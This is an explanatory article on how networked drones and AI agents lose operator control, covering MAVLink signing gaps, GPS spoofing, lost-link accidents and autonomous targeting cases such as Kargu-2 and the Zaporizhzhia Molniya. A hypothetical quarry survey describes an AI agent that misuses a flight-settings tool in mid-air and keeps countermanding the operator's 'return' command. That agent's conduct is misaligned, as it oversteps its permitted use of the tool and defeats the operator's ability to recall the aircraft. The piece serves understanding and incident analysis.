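# Rogue AI agents in networked drones and the spread of autonomous software beyond its original platform

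## What a networked drone is made of, and what "rogue" means

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, steered by a remote operator, its own software, or both. A networked drone also exchanges data with other machines, such as a ground station, a cloud service or other drones. The connection lets an operator command the drone from far away, but other people may also be able to use it to send the drone commands or software. A drone has gone rogue when it acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop it. This can happen without any intention on the drone's part, for example because a connector has corroded or a thief is steering it.

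Software without a vehicle can go rogue too. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act over many steps, and it may use computers that nobody gave it access to, or copy itself onto them. Drones and agents have become one subject because many drones now carry general-purpose computers and engineers have begun letting language models command them. Each machine also has fewer people overseeing it. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the US Department of War announced progress in November 2026 on a program that lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles.

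### From the operator's screen to the motors

An operator can send a drone to a location by clicking a point on a map in a ground control program such as QGroundControl or Mission Planner. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes how operators also use these programs to set speed and altitude, lay out waypoints, and read the drone's position and battery level. The program turns the click into a message. On most open-source drones, the message follows MAVLink, a standard that covers commands (arm, take off, fly to this coordinate) and the reports the drone sends back.

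A radio sends the message over the control link, the connection between a drone and its operator. The link may use ordinary radio bands, Wi-Fi, the mobile phone network or a satellite. The *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands, from the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status. If only the downlink fails, the operator can no longer see what the aircraft is doing but may still be able to command it. If only the uplink fails, the operator can still see what the aircraft is doing but can't command it.

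The message ends at the flight controller, the small computer that keeps the drone stable and carries out movement commands. Its firmware, the autopilot, estimates the aircraft's position and tilt from gyroscopes, accelerometers, a barometer and satellite navigation, compares them with what the command requires, and adjusts the motors. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports that stabilising corrections happen hundreds of times per second. These corrections run onboard and need no network, so a drone that loses its control link keeps flying. It then returns, loiters or lands, depending on the lost-link procedure programmed beforehand.

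Several parties can change the outcome along this path, including whoever sits at the ground station and anyone whose messages the flight controller accepts. PX4 and ArduPilot are the two dominant open-source autopilots. According to PX4's documentation page *MAVLink Message Signing*, signing is off unless the owner turns it on, and an autopilot without it accepts every message. With signing on, each message carries a 13-byte signature, part of which the sender computes from the message, a timestamp and a secret key. The autopilot rejects messages that fail the signature check, apart from a few safety-related types.

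A valid signature proves only that the sender held the key. In PX4's scheme, the ground station, autopilot, companion computer, camera and gimbal all share one key, so the signature alone cannot distinguish an operator's order from one sent by a compromised camera. Signing also doesn't encrypt the traffic, so an eavesdropper can still read it. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* states that nobody has audited the implementation.

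An attacker can also falsify what the sensors receive. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) describes counterfeit satellite-navigation signals that shift a drone's estimate of its position. The autopilot then follows a genuine order but flies the drone to the wrong place.

### The companion computer, firmware updates and other drones

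A flight controller has little computing power to spare, so many drones carry a second, more powerful computer, called a companion computer, to run image processing, navigation or AI models. PX4's *Companion Computers* describes a setup in which the flight controller runs NuttX, a small operating system, and the companion usually runs Linux, with a fast serial or Ethernet cable connecting them. Traffic to and from the ground and the cloud usually passes through the companion. According to ArduPilot's *Companion Computers*, the companion also receives all the autopilot's MAVLink data and can act on it in flight.

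Software on the companion computer can send its own movement commands, and it may be able to withhold the operator's commands or alter the reports that reach the operator's screen. It doesn't need to run on the flight controller to do this.

The distinction depends on the idea of a platform, meaning the machine and operating environment that software was built to run on. A drone with both a flight controller and a companion computer contains two platforms. A program compiled for Linux on the companion computer will not run on the NuttX flight controller, though it can still steer the aircraft by sending the controller messages.

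A firmware update gives more control over a drone than any single command, because it can change how the drone responds to every later command. The manufacturer can issue updates, and so can anyone who obtains its credentials or, on an open system, anyone with a cable. One bad update can affect every drone that installs it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many machines at once because they share the same weakness. Rout and Kumar note that manufacturers typically pre-load flight restrictions, for instance around airports, and that authorities have few ways to enforce a new restriction on a drone that does not comply.

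Drones can also send messages to each other over a mesh network, and in a swarm those messages affect where each drone goes. Most aerial light shows are not swarms. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* explains that the shows use pre-programmed routes and central control, whereas drones in a military swarm have to share information, adapt to losses and distribute decisions among themselves. The article calls that ability largely unproven in combat. An intruder would need access to the central system to interfere with a light show, but a false message from one neighbouring drone may be enough to interfere with a swarm. Yu and colleagues warn that an attack on the software coordinating a group can alter the behaviour of every drone on the network. Such an attack falls short of a worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network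 without human help.

### Degrees of autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers and the flight controller keeps the aircraft level. In pre-programmed flight, a person chooses the waypoints beforehand and the autopilot follows them. With onboard selection, the operator sets a task and software picks the route around an obstacle, or picks which object in the camera image to follow or strike. Nobody has approved that route or object in advance, so the result depends on what the sensors recorded and how the software classified it.

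Regulators use the word "autonomous" differently. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's glossary *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2020) defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow the pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. By that definition, a drone that selects its own targets is not autonomous if a pilot can call it back, but a simpler drone that flies a fixed route and has no receiver is autonomous. Such a flight is not necessarily rogue, because an authority can approve it knowing that nobody will be able to intervene.

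An AI agent composes the steps of a task itself. Not every language model in a drone system does this. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's model would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. A mistranslation could still send drones to the wrong place. Ramos Silva and Burke reviewed 22 earlier systems that joined language models to drones and found that in twelve of them the model produced a program, a mission file or an interpreted instruction once and then played no further part in controlling the flight. An agent keeps making decisions during the flight. In *AerialClaw* (2026), an open-source framework, the model picks one skill, receives the resulting observation and then picks the next.

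Even so, an agent usually operates at a much higher level than motor control. The workflow in *MultiUAV-Plat* (2026) plans missions for several drones but does not handle flight stabilisation. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) proposes a five-level scale and specifies that even at the top level, "LLM-as-Autopilot", the large language model (LLM) would not manipulate the control surfaces directly.

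### Weights, harness and a computer to run them

An agent needs weights, a harness and a computer. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run a copy of it. The harness is the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model and the harness can run on the same computer or on different ones.

In the system that Ramos Silva and Burke built, the operator types a request, and the harness sends it to the model with a description of 98 tools for actions such as taking off or flying to a location. The model outputs text naming a tool and its settings. The harness passes that request to a server, which checks it against safety rules and either rejects it or converts it into a MAVLink command. The result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the mission is complete. The model can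 only request actions, so what an agent can do depends on its tools and the checks behind them.

Models from five providers completed all ten flights of a mission they had not seen before, using two real aircraft with a human safety pilot standing by. Models did worse on long missions. A scripted program completed a 37.8-minute survey, but when a model supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed. The researchers traced some failures to their own tools, which had given the models misleading reports of mission status.

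In this design the weights stay off the aircraft, on a computer in an AI provider's data centre or on a local machine, so a person who captures the drone does not capture the model. Other designs do put models onboard. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration by Scout AI in which a model of more than 100 billion parameters (another word for weights) delegated work to models of about 10 billion running on a ground vehicle and on drones. Running a model on an aircraft takes a lot of power. One onboard design that Ramos Silva and Burke cite ran a 14-billion-parameter model at 5 to 6 tokens per second (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) and drew up to 220 watts. Of the 22 systems they surveyed, only one ran its model on the aircraft in flight.

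Software can move to another machine only if that machine can run it. An agent needs enough memory and processing power for the model's weights and a compatible environment for its harness. A small computer could host the harness alone and query the model over the internet, but the agent would then stop working if the provider cut off access.

### Four routes to loss of control

Aviation has separate terms for orderly and disorderly losses of contact. The FAA defines a lost link as a loss of control in which the aircraft performs a predictable or planned manoeuvre. A glossary from the US National Academies defines a flyaway as the same loss of control, except that the aircraft does not behave in a predictable or planned way. Neither term specifies the cause, and an operator can lose control in four main ways.

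The first route is a fault, in which a part, a program or a link stops working as designed. The second is a wrong objective or perception, in which everything runs as built but the software pursues a badly specified goal or misreads the scene. The third is a takeover, in which another person or an infected machine gives the orders. The fourth is an agent's own unauthorised action, in which the agent, with no outsider directing it, crosses a limit that its operators set. The routes can overlap. If an agent follows instructions that someone hid in data it reads, the case counts as a takeover, even though the agent issued the commands.

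Incident reporting covers these routes unevenly. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report User Guide* (2021) has separate entries for failed components, a malfunctioning control station, security breaches, and lost satellite or control links. It has none for a bad choice by the aircraft's own software or by an agent. An operator would have to explain such a choice under a more general entry, such as the one for why the drone left its planned path or the one for other anomalies that triggered a response.

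A hypothetical case shows why the cause matters. A firm sends a drone to photograph a quarry. The drone is due back after 25 minutes, and at minute 30 the operator presses "return". The map shows it hovering at the far edge of the site, and it stays there.

A drone that stays in place instead of returning may have a failed receiver and a lost-link procedure that somebody set to loiter. In that case, the firm needs to replace the receiver and change the setting. If the receiver works, the collision-avoidance software on the companion computer may have classified a cloud of dust as a wall, which a new receiver would not fix. The software would need to be corrected and tested in dusty conditions, and the operator would need a way to override it.

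Alternatively, an intruder may have reached the firm's network and sent the drone an order to hold position, which the drone accepted because message signing was off. Better obstacle detection would not prevent this. The firm has to shut the intruder out, turn on signing with a new key, and inspect every other drone the intruder could have reached.

Now suppose an AI agent is running the survey, with instructions to finish at 25 minutes. Some photographs come out blurred. The agent has a tool for changing flight settings, which the firm permits it to use only before take-off, but it uses the tool in the air to suspend the return and retake the pictures. Each time the operator presses "return", the agent sends another command to hold. The aircraft has no fault and nobody has hacked the system. The firm has to cut off the agent's access and put a check on its commands that the model cannot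 bypass. Recovering the drone would not stop the agent, which may be running in a data centre and may have access to other machines.

These all appear as the same motionless icon on the operator's map. To tell them apart, the firm needs the radio's error records, the companion computer's images, the origin of each command and a log of the agent's tool calls. It needs copies of these that neither an intruder nor the agent could have altered.

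## When the control link fails and the machine flies on

Operators of uncrewed aircraft lose their control links often enough that designers plan for it. This is usually harmless because the drone follows its lost-link procedure, and the operator regains contact or collects the aircraft from where it landed. The serious cases occur when the procedure doesn't start or uses bad information.

### The lost-link procedure

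The procedure begins with a timer. A ground station normally sends short messages at regular intervals, even when the operator has no orders to give, and the autopilot restarts the timer whenever one arrives. If the timer passes a set limit, the software treats the link as lost. The timer detects only a failed uplink, so if the downlink fails alone, the procedure never starts and the drone continues its task.

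The length of the wait is a compromise. If a drone turned for home at every brief gap in reception, it would rarely finish a job, but while it waits, it keeps following its last order. At 15 metres per second, it flies another 300 metres during a 20-second wait.

When the link fails, the software has to make the aircraft return, loiter, land or end the flight. Operators of larger aircraft plan this response in advance and share the plan with air traffic control. The FAA expects a lost-link procedure to include at least a route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures, and places to end the flight deliberately if recovery isn't feasible. According to the pilot-training site CFI Notebook, some aircraft also switch their transponders to code 7400, which shows controllers that the link is lost and the aircraft is flying a stored profile. If the aircraft departs from that profile, controllers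 turn to their emergency rules.

Small drones have simpler versions of the same options. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes the flight modes of one example, the Newton V2.2, a 725-gram quadcopter that the Chinese company Damoda built for light shows. In return mode, the drone flies back to a point above its launch location. In loiter mode, it holds its position and height until it receives a new command. In land mode, it descends to whatever is directly below.

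Returning requires the most information, because the drone needs its own position, the home position, and an altitude that clears the obstacles in between. Pilot Institute, a training company, tells pilots to check the stored home point and return altitude before each flight, since the drone will use them even if they are wrong. The Newton has no collision-avoidance sensors, so ATSB warns that ordering a whole swarm home at once would probably cause many of the drones to collide.

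Loitering also needs a valid position, and it can last only until the battery or fuel runs out. Landing needs less information, but the drone may be above a road, a crowd or a harbour. Deliberately ending the flight, for instance by stopping the motors, needs little more than working software and an empty area below.

### Jamming and false positions

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one. If someone jams only the control link, the drone should start its lost-link procedure and navigate home. If someone jams only satellite navigation, the operator can still fly the drone by hand. The Newton has a mode for this that ignores satellite positions and lets a pilot steer with a hand controller.

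The automatic return needs a position signal and manual flight needs a control link, so interference that blocks both leaves the drone unable to find its way home or receive steering from its pilot. It may still hold its height or descend, but it will drift with the wind.

A receiver can also be deceived into reporting a false position. The ATSB explains that the receiver first loses the genuine satellite signals and then locks onto counterfeit ones. Because the false position looks valid, the autopilot has no reason to change modes, whereas it can treat a jammed receiver's report of no position as a fault.

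Suppose counterfeit signals make a drone's position appear 500 metres east of where it really is, and then the control link fails. The drone flies towards home until its reported position matches the stored home point. It then lands 500 metres west of home, even though the timer, the stored route and the software all worked.

Investigators can catch this kind of error if they have an independent record of where the drone was. After a drone light show in Melbourne went wrong in 2023, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau compared the positions on the ground station's map with footage from street cameras. The positions matched, so the investigators could rule out false satellite signals.

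### A command that arrived at the wrong moment

The lost-link procedure is also software and can have bugs. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. Ground operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. FlightGlobal reported that the Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to base if it lost contact, but it flew north-west, away from the base.

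Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that the helicopter was at 2,000 feet when it crossed the outer ring of the restricted zone around Washington. It flew about 23 miles before the operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed it at Webster Field, part of the same air station. There were no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft.

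The Navy said it had found a software anomaly that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures. A rear admiral called it a "software logic flaw". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* reported that a command apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and the helicopter abandoned the routine.

If that account is right, the flaw lay in the changeover between operator control and autonomous flight. Testers could confirm separately that the helicopter followed commands and that it returned when it lost the radio link, and still miss a fault that appears only when a command arrives during the brief changeover. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights and wrote a software fix. But it made its statements before the investigation had finished, and the detail about timing comes from press coverage rather than a published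 accident report.

The flaw mattered more because the link was unreliable. In 2011 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed datalink reliability among the Fire Scout problems that the Navy should correct before fielding the system widely. According to a test report quoted by UAS Vision, the primary and secondary links "would drop out unexpectedly" even in ideal conditions. Each dropout started the lost-link logic again, and the rare timing fault could occur each time.

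A second ground station saved the Fire Scout. The Register also mentions an MQ-9 Reaper, a much larger armed drone, whose operators lost control of it over Afghanistan and never regained it. A crewed US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

### How far a runaway can go

On 31 January 2017 soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched an RQ-7B Shadow, a 450-pound surveillance aircraft, and lost their link to it soon after takeoff. That link reaches about 77 miles from the ground station, according to Stars and Stripes. The Army searched the area, found nothing and concluded that the aircraft had probably disintegrated nearby. It had flown about 630 miles to near Evergreen, Colorado, where a hiker found it in a tree, missing a wing, on 9 February.

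The 77 miles describe the radio. They don't limit the aircraft once it has stopped responding to the radio, and from then on its range depends on fuel. Stars and Stripes gives the Shadow's endurance as nine hours. Radar data from the Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, put the aircraft about 400 miles into its flight after five hours and ten minutes. That is enough for a rough estimate of its reach:

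- Average speed over the ground: 400 miles ÷ 5.17 hours ≈ 77 miles per hour
- Possible reach: 77 miles per hour × 9 hours ≈ 700 miles

Strong south-westerly winds were blowing into Colorado that day, so the drone's reach would probably have been shorter in still air. The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* gives the tracked distance as 500 miles, which would raise the estimate to about 870. The lower figure of 400 miles fits the rest of the record better, since the crash site was another 232 miles from the last radar contact and the two distances add up to 632.

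So the Shadow could travel roughly nine times as far as its control link could reach. The area to search grows with the square of the distance, so a circle with a radius of 700 miles covers about 80 times the area of one with a radius of 77 miles.

StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2017) reported that there was no fire at the crash site and inferred that the Shadow had flown until its fuel ran out. That is plausible. At the same average speed, the last 232 miles would have taken three hours, making the whole flight a little over eight hours. Climbing to at least 12,000 feet to clear the mountains would have used extra fuel. But the aircraft may have hit the tree with some fuel left.

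The reason the Shadow didn't turn back is less clear. Its software can return it to the launch point after a lost link. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on drone policy, suggested to Stars and Stripes that this programming may have failed and left the aircraft flying on its last heading. The radar track doesn't entirely fit that explanation, because the Shadow flew east and then turned sharply north after crossing into New Mexico. The Army withheld details while it investigated, and it doesn't appear to have published a finding.

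The US Air Force did publish findings on two MQ-1B Predators that it lost later that year. On 21 August a crew permanently lost contact with one about 90 minutes into a mission. Air Combat Command said the manufacturer had examined the wreckage and judged that the most likely cause was a failure of the aircraft's primary control module. On 4 September another crew lost its satellite link about 16 hours into a flight. As Aviation Today (2019) reported, the official finding was that the crew could not re-establish the link for "unknown reasons", and the aircraft's location was still unknown, so there was no wreckage to examine.

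### One cause, many drones

A drone show flies hundreds of nearly identical aircraft in the same airspace, using the same software and radio signals. On 25 May 2026, Skymagic was flying the show Star-Bound over Cockle Bay for the Vivid Sydney festival. The NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay* had announced a fleet of 1,000 drones. During the 7:30 p.m. performance, 89 drones came down, 83 in the water and six on the boardwalk (DroneXL, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and the organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

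Skymagic blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off. Its statement, quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, said that some drones had begun failsafe landings because of "compromised positional accuracy". The pilots then stopped the fleet in mid-air, assessed it and sent the unaffected drones home. On this account, the 89 drones landed as programmed, but over water. They fit the FAA's definition of a lost link better than its definition of a flyaway, which describes the Fire Scout and the Shadow.

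The company said it had no sign of foul play but was still investigating all possibilities. The ATSB opened its own investigation, which it expects to finish in the fourth quarter of 2026, and lists "Datalink" among the occurrence categories (ATSB, 2026). That listing isn't a finding, so radio interference remains the operator's explanation until the final report appears.

A radio problem can prevent show drones from determining their positions precisely enough to fly close together. Newtons may fly about 1.5 metres apart, while ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by several metres. The operator therefore places a fixed receiver near the show and uses its measurements to correct the drones' positions to within centimetres. If Skymagic's drones work in a similar way, interference with those corrections could have made many of their position estimates unreliable within moments.

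Independent faults would cause far smaller losses. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a show, from problems such as a cracked propeller or a bad battery that don't affect the other drones. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001, or one drone. The chance of losing ten or more is about one in ten million, and losing 89 would be practically impossible.

A common-cause failure, in which a single fault caused all 89 losses, explains them much better than independent faults do. Independent faults could also have caused 89 losses if the fault rate were far higher, at about 9 per cent. But a full rehearsal would then have lost dozens of drones as well, and Skymagic says its system reacted properly in tests and rehearsals.

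Average failure rates can hide this risk. Suppose the drones in a second fleet never fail individually but share a fault that brings down all 1,000 of them in one show out of a thousand. The average loss is again one drone per show. But while the first fleet's operator occasionally loses a drone and repairs it, the second's will probably see hundreds of perfect shows before losing the whole fleet in one night.

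An accident in Melbourne shows how this can happen. On 14 July 2023, a pilot launched 500 Newton drones over Victoria Harbour. The completed ATSB investigation found that the wind in the show area was more than twice the manufacturer's limit of 15.6 knots. The ground station displayed the wind speed, but the pilot didn't know about the display and the software had no alarm for it. The pilot had relied on a handheld meter at ground level.

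Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, the ground station showed errors on 45 drones. Over the next 30 seconds, another 78 appeared out of position. The swarm still moved off automatically towards the show area. The pilot ordered it to loiter, but the first order reached no drones because the pilot hadn't selected any. The second reached every drone that was still connected, but a drone can't hold its position while the wind is pushing it away.

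Drones collided and crossed the geofence, the software boundary around their permitted area. Up to ten reported autopilot failures, and the pilot had never seen more than one at a time. Within 20 seconds the ground station lost its connection to almost 400 drones. Some were loitering, some were trying to return and others were landing where they were. Seven of the drones still connected were trying to continue the show. The company lost 427 of its 500 drones in the harbour.

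The lost connections came late in this sequence. If the record showed only a ground station suddenly losing 400 drones, the cause would look like a radio failure rather than wind. The operator now flies individual drones to measure the wind before a show. Because the drones share the same weakness, one can reveal a condition that would bring down all the others.

Backup parts offer less protection. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), by the researchers Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, describes how extra motors, backup flight computers and fault-tolerant software keep a single failure from destroying an autonomous aircraft. But a second flight computer doesn't help if both computers receive the same wrong position. Mejias and Roberts want more attention paid to what an aircraft does after something has failed, including whether it can find a landing place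 away from people. A drone in the Newton's land mode comes down wherever it is, without looking for such a place.

### Failures between programs

None of these accidents required an AI with aims of its own. Neither did two 2025 accidents with US Navy drone boats, even though the Navy was testing the boats for their autonomy.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off the California coast the month before. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and two of its sources verified them. In another test weeks earlier, a BlackSea drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water and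 survived.

Reuters, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge, reported that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon unit that had acquired the technology indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the autonomous software, and gave no public reason.

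If the source is right, the failed connection was between two pieces of software, so a timer on the operator's radio might never have detected the failure. Engineers would need a similar timer between the programs, and a safe action for the boat to take when that timer runs out. Stopping, the obvious choice, doesn't always prevent a collision, since the boat that stalled off California had already stopped when the other one hit it. The moving boat also needed a way to detect the obstacle, or an operator who could stop it in time.

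## When an autonomous machine picks the wrong target or the wrong means

A machine can follow its software exactly and still attack the wrong thing. The software may misread the scene, or its designers may have stated the goal so badly that the highest-scoring action is one they never wanted. Better sensors reduce misreading but don't correct a badly stated goal. They may even make such a goal more dangerous, because software with more information about its surroundings can find more ways to raise its score.

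Militaries have killed their own people after software misinterpreted sensor data. In the most famous story about a badly stated goal, a US Air Force drone attacks its operator during a test, but that test never took place.

### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them, for example as aircraft or missiles, by their speed, height and path. It can fire automatically or on its crew's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

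The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to board of inquiry findings published by the UK Ministry of Defence in 2004, the software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The board found the criteria for that class too broad, because they covered missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado also didn't answer the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

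Nobody knows for certain why the Tornado didn't answer, but the board thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the aircraft's identification equipment. It also listed the battery's isolation as a contributing factor. Much of the unit's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture that might have corrected the software.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US investigators concluded that the Patriot unit had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. The source of the false missile track is less clear. Paul Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), discusses possible interference between Patriot radars covering the same area. He also reports that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution while the system was in automatic firing mode, and it fired. If so, the officer's order removed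 the last barrier to a launch that no one had ordered.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic, criticised the friend-or-foe equipment and recommended more control by operators. It also contrasted about 41,000 coalition flights with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot units engaged.

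That imbalance makes even very accurate software dangerous. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for one:

- False alarms: 41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4
- Real alarms: 9
- Share of alarms that are friendly aircraft: 4 ÷ 13 ≈ 31 per cent

The error rate is hypothetical, and many of the flights never came near a Patriot. But the calculation shows how a crew could be right that the software almost never misidentifies an aircraft and still shoot down a friendly one in nearly a third of its engagements. A crew member who approves each launch can prevent this only if they have information that the software lacks or has misread, and enough time to use it.

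### The Oerlikon gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at the Lohatla training ground. The gun swung out of its firing sector and fired a short burst along the line of neighbouring guns. In early press reports, the suspected cause was the computer that helps aim the gun, and the accident became a standard example of a robot weapon killing soldiers on its own side.

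In January 2008 Mosiuoa Lekota, then defence minister, announced that a military board of inquiry had traced the accident to a mechanical failure, a sheared pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. By that account, the gun didn't misidentify anybody. A mechanical stop that kept the barrels within their sector might have saved the soldiers, but better target recognition would not have.

Press reports conflicted on how much of the gun's automatic equipment was operating, and some specialists continued to suspect the electronics. The broken pin is a better explanation for the gun's swing than for its firing during the swing. But the case for a software error is mainly speculation from the days after the accident, before the board had reported.

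### What the Kargu-2 report established

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that the Turkish company STM builds as a loitering munition, a weapon that searches or waits over an area and then destroys itself in an attack. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts on Libya described its use near Tripoli a year earlier, when government-allied forces drove back troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. News organisations later presented the episode as possibly the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

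The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage, in which the panel said that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit which target. The sentence about programming describes what the Kargu-2 could do without a connection, and doesn't establish that its operators had cut the connection during a particular strike. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel also didn't say for certain that the weapon had killed anyone. Aviation Week found that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source.

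Turkish officials and industry rejected the account. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that Turkish forces had an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites anonymous sources who said that the drones flew themselves to the target area and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. These sources are no easier to check than the panel's, and Demir had an interest in defending a Turkish export.

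STM's own publicity makes the denials less persuasive. According to Al-Monitor, the company described an autonomous mode in which the Kargu-2 could attack with no data connection. The weapon was apparently in Libya, but the public evidence doesn't show that anyone used the autonomous mode there.

### The drone over Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. That evening, RegioNews (2026) reported the regional administration's first count of two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The explosion killed three people in all: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

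Seven weeks later the New York Times reported, based on Ukrainian military officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, that software aboard the drone had chosen its final target. Meduza (2026) sets out their reasoning. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia mass-produces. About six flew together, and Ukrainian air defence detected no radio signals from any of them. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.

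The modules were unencrypted, so investigators could read them. They reported finding terrain images, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of object it should recognise and attack. In their reconstruction, a person programmed the drone to fly to the filling station, and the software then picked an object there, probably the propane tanks.

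The missing antenna is weak evidence for that last step, because a drone that flies to a fixed coordinate and explodes doesn't need one either. The list of target classes is stronger evidence, because such a drone wouldn't need a list. But all the investigators who read the code came from one side of the war, and Yildirim (2026) notes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

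Officials showed the reporters wreckage from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that Russia had used Jetson Orin modules in them. Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. Nvidia's confirmation doesn't establish what software the fatal drone ran.

Even if the Ukrainian reconstruction is entirely right, the software's choice of target did not directly kill the three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone flew into the wall of an apartment block on its way to the filling station and exploded close to people sheltering below. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the building. But the people who launched the drone had sent explosives to a civilian filling station, and a hit on the propane tanks could have killed more people.

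Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. It counts as documented because Ukrainian specialists had examined the drone's hardware and software. The UN panel had considerably less evidence for the Kargu-2.

Other evidence suggests the Molniya was part of a wider programme. Before the July attack, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer. According to Digi24, a Romanian broadcaster, he had previously seen that arrangement only on the V2U, another Russian drone, and warned that a drone detector would no longer protect people. Many detectors work by picking up radio signals, which these drones don't send. UA.News later quoted him in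 *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* as saying that Ukrainian forces detected dozens of such Molniyas every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector.

Jamming operator links doesn't work against drones that fly without them. Zaporizhzhia's defenders have instead put up about 240 miles of netting, according to Tom's Hardware, and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks so that image-recognition software won't recognise them. If the sheeting works, the software may select something else that looks like a propane tank.

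### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, a few weeks before the Zaporizhzhia attack, New Scientist reported a claim about Ukraine's own drones. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, had described a test in about mid-2024 near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He was speaking at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy.

The Ukrainian news site Glavcom describes the procedure most fully. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode, in which they searched an assigned area and attacked whatever their software recognised. Operators received no video and could not intervene. Afterwards, people flew other drones over the area to see the results. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

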